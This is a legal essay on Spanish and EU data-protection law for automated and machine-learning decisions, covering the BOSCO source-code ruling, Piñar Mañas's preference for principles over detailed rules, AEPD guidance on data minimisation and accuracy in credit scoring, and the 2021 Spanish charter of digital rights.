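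Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on that chapter's rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. During any postponement, a bank could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk, so it owes no explanation under Article 86. An applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR where she can.

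### BOSCO and access to source code

Spain's best-known ruling on algorithmic transparency, which has a different legal basis, concerns BOSCO, a government program that electricity suppliers use to check whether a household qualifies for a discount on its bill. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that the program was denying the discount to some people entitled to it, and asked for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and public security, and the lower courts agreed. On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned those decisions and ordered the government to give Civio access to the code.

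The ruling rests on Spain's 2013 transparency act and the constitutional right of access to public records, not on the GDPR. Someone claiming an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) would have to show that BOSCO had made a decision about them, but Civio did not. The transparency act does not help against a private bank or credit agency, however, because its scoring program is not public information.

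Cerrillo and Velasco (2025) note other reasons why public bodies withhold information: they often do not have it, and they sometimes keep it back so that people cannot evade the effects of automated decisions. The worry about evasion is reasonable for a program that selects tax returns for inspection, but much weaker for BOSCO, because the conditions for the discount are already published in law and a household that learns how to meet them has done nothing wrong.

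The Supreme Court's order to release thousands of lines of code is consistent with the CJEU's view that a formula is inadequate, because the code is for people who can read it and check whether the program applies the law correctly to everyone. A pensioner whom BOSCO has refused needs to know which condition she failed, and source code is a poor way to explain that. She depends instead on the authority giving reasons, which Quintana, writing on public bodies' use of algorithms, treats as a substantive requirement for automated administrative decisions.

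BOSCO also suited this kind of inspection because people had written its rules by hand. If the government had used a machine-learning model, the code might have shown little more than how the model was trained. Civio would also have needed the trained model, and probably the data behind it, to find out why eligible households were losing their discount.

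## Applying data-protection principles to machine learning

BOSCO applied rules that people had written, but a bank that uses machine learning may refit its model every few months. A statute written around this year's model could be out of date before a court applies it. In the 2018 lecture, Piñar Mañas addresses this kind of problem by arguing that the newer and more specific a subject is, the more the law should rely on general principles instead of detailed rules.

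### The return to principles

Piñar Mañas thinks lawmakers who follow each invention closely risk improvising rules that become obsolete before anyone has fully applied them. For example, a rule on how long banks may keep magnetic tapes would be useless now, but a rule that they may keep data only as long as they need it still works.

Piñar Mañas takes the idea from his teacher Eduardo García de Enterría, and reads out a long passage from 1961. In it, García de Enterría argues that legal scholars should uncover the principles beneath statutes instead of just classifying them. He was answering an old taunt by the German jurist Julius von Kirchmann, that three words from the legislator can turn whole libraries into rubbish. García de Enterría replied that the great jurists' books had survived because they expressed lasting principles. He thought Roman law was superior because its jurists reasoned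 from principles, even if other peoples had better statutes.

Piñar Mañas moves this argument from books to legislation, which is a bigger step than he acknowledges. A book about principles may outlast the statute it discusses, but if a statute itself consists of principles, it may last only because it leaves most questions open. The meaning of "principles" also changes. García de Enterría meant the ideas that hold a legal system together, whether or not a statute states them. The GDPR's principles are written rules in Article 5, and a controller that breaks them risks the higher level of fines.

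Piñar Mañas also wants lawyers to consider law, technology and ethics together. He starts from a 2001 debate between the Italian jurist Natalino Irti and the Italian philosopher Emanuele Severino. Irti held that law gives order to whatever it regulates, while Severino predicted that technology would become the rule that everything else had to follow. Piñar Mañas thinks the law should not hold back technical progress, but should not let unscrupulous people act unchecked either. He adds ethics because he doubts that law alone is enough, and gives research ethics committees as an example. He doesn't explain what should happen when the three conflict, for example when a bank's model is lawful and predicts well but an ethics committee finds its use of postcodes unfair.

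### Self-regulation and Article 24

Piñar Mañas would have the law set the essential principles and procedures and leave much of the detail to the organisations it regulates. Codes of conduct or binding corporate rules would adapt those principles and procedures to particular cases more quickly than legislation can. He insists that a code must bind those who adopt it, because otherwise it is a mere declaration with no legal effect for anyone else.

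He also insists that self-regulation has no place in defining fundamental rights. This is sound but hard to apply, because a rule that looks technical can affect those rights. Suppose Spain's banks adopted a code stating that credit scoring requires five years of account history. The GDPR allows a bank to use only the data it needs, so the code would help to determine how much of a customer's financial history the bank may examine. The GDPR partly addresses this problem by requiring a data protection authority to approve codes of conduct.

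Piñar Mañas reads Article 24 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to comply with the Regulation and be able to prove it, as an example of regulation that depends on the organisation's own responsible commitment. A bank whose model treats every applicant lawfully still fails to meet this requirement if it kept no evidence of how it chose and checked the data.

Piñar Mañas expects regulators and judges to give fuller reasons for their decisions in return for their wider discretion. Those reasons would help a bank contest a fine, and over the years they might develop into something like detailed rules. But they come after the event, and an engineer about to train a model needs guidance beforehand.

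### Purpose limitation

Piñar Mañas does not apply the principles of purpose limitation, data minimisation or accuracy to machine learning in the lecture. Current Spanish guidance on applying them is in the AEPD's *Exactitud, idoneidad y calidad de los datos en tratamientos de datos personales*, a technical note of July 2026. The note also covers older statistical methods such as logistic regression, so it still applies if a bank chooses a simpler model.

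Under the principle of purpose limitation, a controller must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not use the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Training a model often means reusing data collected for another purpose. A bank, for example, collects repayment records to manage its loans, but using them to train a model that judges future applicants is a different purpose. The bank could also use the model for further purposes, such as finding customers who would accept an expensive credit card.

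The AEPD treats developing a model and using it as separate processing activities. It also says developers can define what data they need only once they know the conditions in which the model will be used. Under this approach, a bank shouldn't gather data first and look for a use afterwards.

This answer is incomplete because, even if training has its own purpose, the bank must still show that it may use past borrowers' data for that purpose. Unless the borrowers consent or a law allows the reuse, the GDPR requires the bank to compare the new purpose with the old one, considering the link between them, the context in which it collected the data and the possible consequences for borrowers. The AEPD says little about that comparison in the note.

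### Gil on consent and legitimate interest

Gil González (2020) had already separated building a model from using it in *El interés legítimo en el tratamiento de datos personales masivos*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Piñar Mañas and Alberto Díaz-Romeral. She divides big data into three phases: collecting the data, analysing them to build a model, and applying the model. She places the profiling of individuals in the third phase and does not consider the result of the second to be personal data.

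That is plausible for a general finding, such as that people with several missed payments default more often. But the European Data Protection Board warned in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because someone may be able to extract information about individuals from it. A bank therefore has to check whether its own model is anonymous.

Gil's main subject is the legal basis for using the data. She argues that consent works badly because people do not read the information they receive and nobody can foresee every later use. A bank that made loans in 2019 could hardly have asked borrowers to approve a model it first thought of in 2026. She concludes that consent is becoming less important.

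She examines legitimate interest as an alternative to consent. This basis lets a controller process data it needs for a legitimate interest, unless the person's interests and rights outweigh that interest. She acknowledges that it is more complex to apply and lacks clear criteria. She also discusses the AEPD's response to a consultation from the Spanish banking association, distinguishing basic from intensive profiling.

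These arguments are Gil's, and Piñar Mañas's supervision of the thesis does not mean he endorsed them. He had expressed a similar worry in 2008, when he wrote that individuals can do little against technology that gathers data invisibly.

### Data minimisation

Under the principle of minimisation, data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Engineers often find out which data are useful only by training a model on them, and adding more data often improves the model at least slightly. A developer could therefore describe almost any data as necessary.

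Under the AEPD's approach, the controller first decides how well the system must perform in its intended use, then works out what data that requires. A dataset too poor to build such a system isn't necessary, and the controller may access it only as far as it must to assess its quality. In effect, the accuracy principle sets a minimum quality for the data, and minimisation sets a maximum, since using data that are more detailed or more frequent than the purpose requires also breaches it.

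Suppose a bank tests its model on pairs of past borrowers, one who repaid and one who defaulted, and wants the model, in at least 80% of pairs, to give the better score to the one who repaid. The model reaches 81% with one year of account history and 82% with five. One year is enough to meet the target, so the other four are hard to justify. But the bank chose the target, and if it had chosen 82%, it could have claimed to need all five years. It could also have fairly argued that a better model wrongly refuses fewer people. The AEPD asks for objective criteria and verifiable evidence but does not say what level of performance a lender may aim for.

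It does point to techniques that reduce the amount of data. In active learning, the developer selects the examples the model will learn most from, and so may need fewer people's records. In federated learning, developers train the model where the data are already stored, so nobody has to collect all the records in one database.

### Accuracy

Data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and controllers must take reasonable steps to correct or delete data that are inaccurate for their purpose. In machine learning, the accuracy of each record may matter less than the suitability of the dataset as a whole, and developers sometimes deliberately insert false values.

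The AEPD accepts this because it ties accuracy to the purpose. In one of its examples, the salaries of two people in Valencia are missing, and the developer fills both gaps with 22,250 euros, the average of the two known Valencian salaries. The figure is probably wrong for both people, but the dataset may still be accurate enough to train a model. The AEPD also shows the gaps filled with the average for the whole table, which it gives as 65,150 euros. The known salaries average 47,380 euros, so filled-in values need checking too. Conversely, a dataset can be unsuitable even if every record is true. Another example lists the salaries of seven men and one woman, which would be a poor basis for estimating women's pay.

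In a third example, about credit, residents of one Madrid postcode have an average credit-history rating of 0.65, against 0.85 for everyone else in the table. The AEPD treats the difference as bias and corrects it by adding 0.2 to each resident's rating. But those residents earn between 28,000 and 32,000 euros, while the others earn between 58,000 and 72,000, so their lower ratings might reflect real difficulty in paying bills. Whether a lender should count that against them is a question of fairness that can't be answered by applying the principle of accuracy.

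The AEPD is stricter about results that affect particular people. A credit score is itself personal data, and a model that performs well overall can still be wrong about individuals. If one of the missed payments recorded for the woman with the score of 540 is a mistake, it will make almost no difference to a model trained on her record and 49,999 others. But when the credit agency calculates her own score, the mistake lowers it by 40 points. She can have the mistake corrected, because the AEPD's flexible reading leaves the right to rectification intact.

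The history of the accuracy principle supports Piñar Mañas. The 1995 Directive tied accuracy to the purpose of the processing, and the GDPR kept very similar wording. Spain's 1999 act was more specific, requiring data to reflect the person's current situation truthfully. The AEPD thinks many people still read the GDPR that way out of habit, and warns that this could force developers to collect more data than they need. The general wording therefore suits machine learning better than the specific wording. But because it can allow invented salaries, it also makes it easier for careless controllers to make excuses.

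### Are principles too vague for engineers?

An engineer who may use only "necessary" data doesn't know whether that means one year of account history or five. Two competent engineers could disagree in good faith, and might not learn which was right until the AEPD fined one of their employers. Spanish legal scholars have made a related criticism. A chapter in a collection published by Marcial Pons calls excessively general rules insufficient to protect rights, and discusses design duties that can be effectively verified.

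The AEPD asks controllers to turn the principles into measurable requirements. A team that includes at least data scientists and data-protection specialists should set these requirements and keep them under review. The controller should document where the data came from, how it changed them, and why it included or excluded them. The AEPD warns against "checkbox quality", meaning going through a standard list without considering the purpose or the evidence. This is good advice for a large bank, but a small lender with no specialists might find a list useful. Piñar Mañas was already worried in 2016 about how such organisations would cope.

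The guidance also came late, eight years after the GDPR began to apply. The AEPD had issued more general guidance on AI in 2020 and 2021, but Santos (2026), in *La AEPD vincula la exactitud del RGPD a la finalidad del tratamiento*, describes the note's subject as little developed until then. Two months before the note, the AEPD's president, Lorenzo Cotino, asked for "clear" rules on using personal data to train AI, according to the law firm Ecija in *The AEPD requests "clear" regulations on the use of personal data* (2026). The engineers' complaint is hard to dismiss when the head of the authority that applies the principles wants clearer rules.

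More detailed legislation has not solved the problem either. The AI Act has an article on training data for high-risk systems, but it still relies on open terms such as "relevant" and "sufficiently representative". The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules largely because the technical standards that would explain them were delayed.

It therefore seems best to keep the principles in legislation and put the detail in standards and official guidance, which are easier to replace. Piñar Mañas proposes something similar but expects organisations to write more of the detail themselves. For machine learning, the authority probably has to write more of the detail and do so sooner.

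### The right not to be digital

Piñar Mañas also argues that regulation should centre on the person, and that "digital" is only an adjective. In his view, the law should first recognise the rights of every human being, and then those of people who use digital technology. He includes access to the internet on equal terms and a right not to be digital in the second group.

His example is from Spanish administrative law, where a 2007 act gave citizens the right to deal with public bodies electronically. The 2015 act that replaced it obliges some people to do so, including companies, public employees and members of professions with compulsory registration, such as lawyers. He objects that having digital tools is very different from having to use them. He believes people who choose not to use new technology themselves should still be able to benefit from it in their dealings with public authorities.

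For a pensioner applying for the electricity discount that BOSCO checks, such a right could mean applying on paper or at a counter, with a person to help her. It would not necessarily change the decision, because an official could type her paper application into BOSCO and get the same refusal. To avoid that, she would need a right to have a person decide, and Piñar Mañas does not take the proposal that far. The proposed right also would not stop an authority from profiling her with data it already holds. But it would help someone who could not complete the online form, for whom Article 22 and the duty to explain are of little use.

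### The 2021 charter of digital rights

Piñar Mañas took part in two government projects on digital rights. In 2017 the Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital's *Integrantes del Grupo de Trabajo sobre Derechos Digitales de los Ciudadanos* listed him as one of seven experts in a working group. He then joined the group that advised on the 2021 charter. The credits published by the Gobierno de España list him as one of twelve experts, alongside a coordinator and five rapporteurs, but do not show that he drafted any particular clause.

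One clause comes close to his right not to be digital. Under the text published by the Gobierno de España, people who cannot or do not want to use digital resources should have alternatives in the physical world, on equal terms. However, the clause excludes anyone already legally obliged to deal with public bodies electronically. It therefore does not help a lawyer who would prefer to file a paper form, although the duty on professionals was part of Piñar Mañas's complaint. In *La Carta de Derechos Digitales*, a 2022 commentary he edited before becoming president of the AEPD, Cotino Hueso adds that the 2015 act gives a right to help with electronic procedures only to people who are not obliged to use them, and so leaves out those who need it most.

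For public bodies that use artificial intelligence, the charter adds to the explanations and challenges to decisions already described. These bodies should disclose what data a system uses, its margin of error, and whether it makes the decision or only informs it. They should also assess the effect on digital rights when they design algorithms for fully or partly automated decisions. Decisions that involve discretion should stay with people unless the law allows automation with suitable safeguards.

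The government weakened some of this during drafting. Cotino Hueso reports that an earlier version would have required an act of parliament, or a rule of equal rank, before a machine could make discretionary decisions. The final version accepts any legal rule, which could include the government's own regulations. The wording on access to source code also changed, from the law "will" regulate it to the law "may" regulate it. He considers the part on public administration one of the best in the charter, but thinks the document as a whole is too cautious. He thinks its drafters could have aimed higher because it is not binding, but he finds little in it that was not already law.

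Disclosing the margin of error could be especially useful with machine learning. Suppose an authority disclosed that its program wrongly refuses 3 in every 100 eligible households. A pensioner who believed she qualified would have a reason to ask for a review, even if she could not identify a mistake in her own case.
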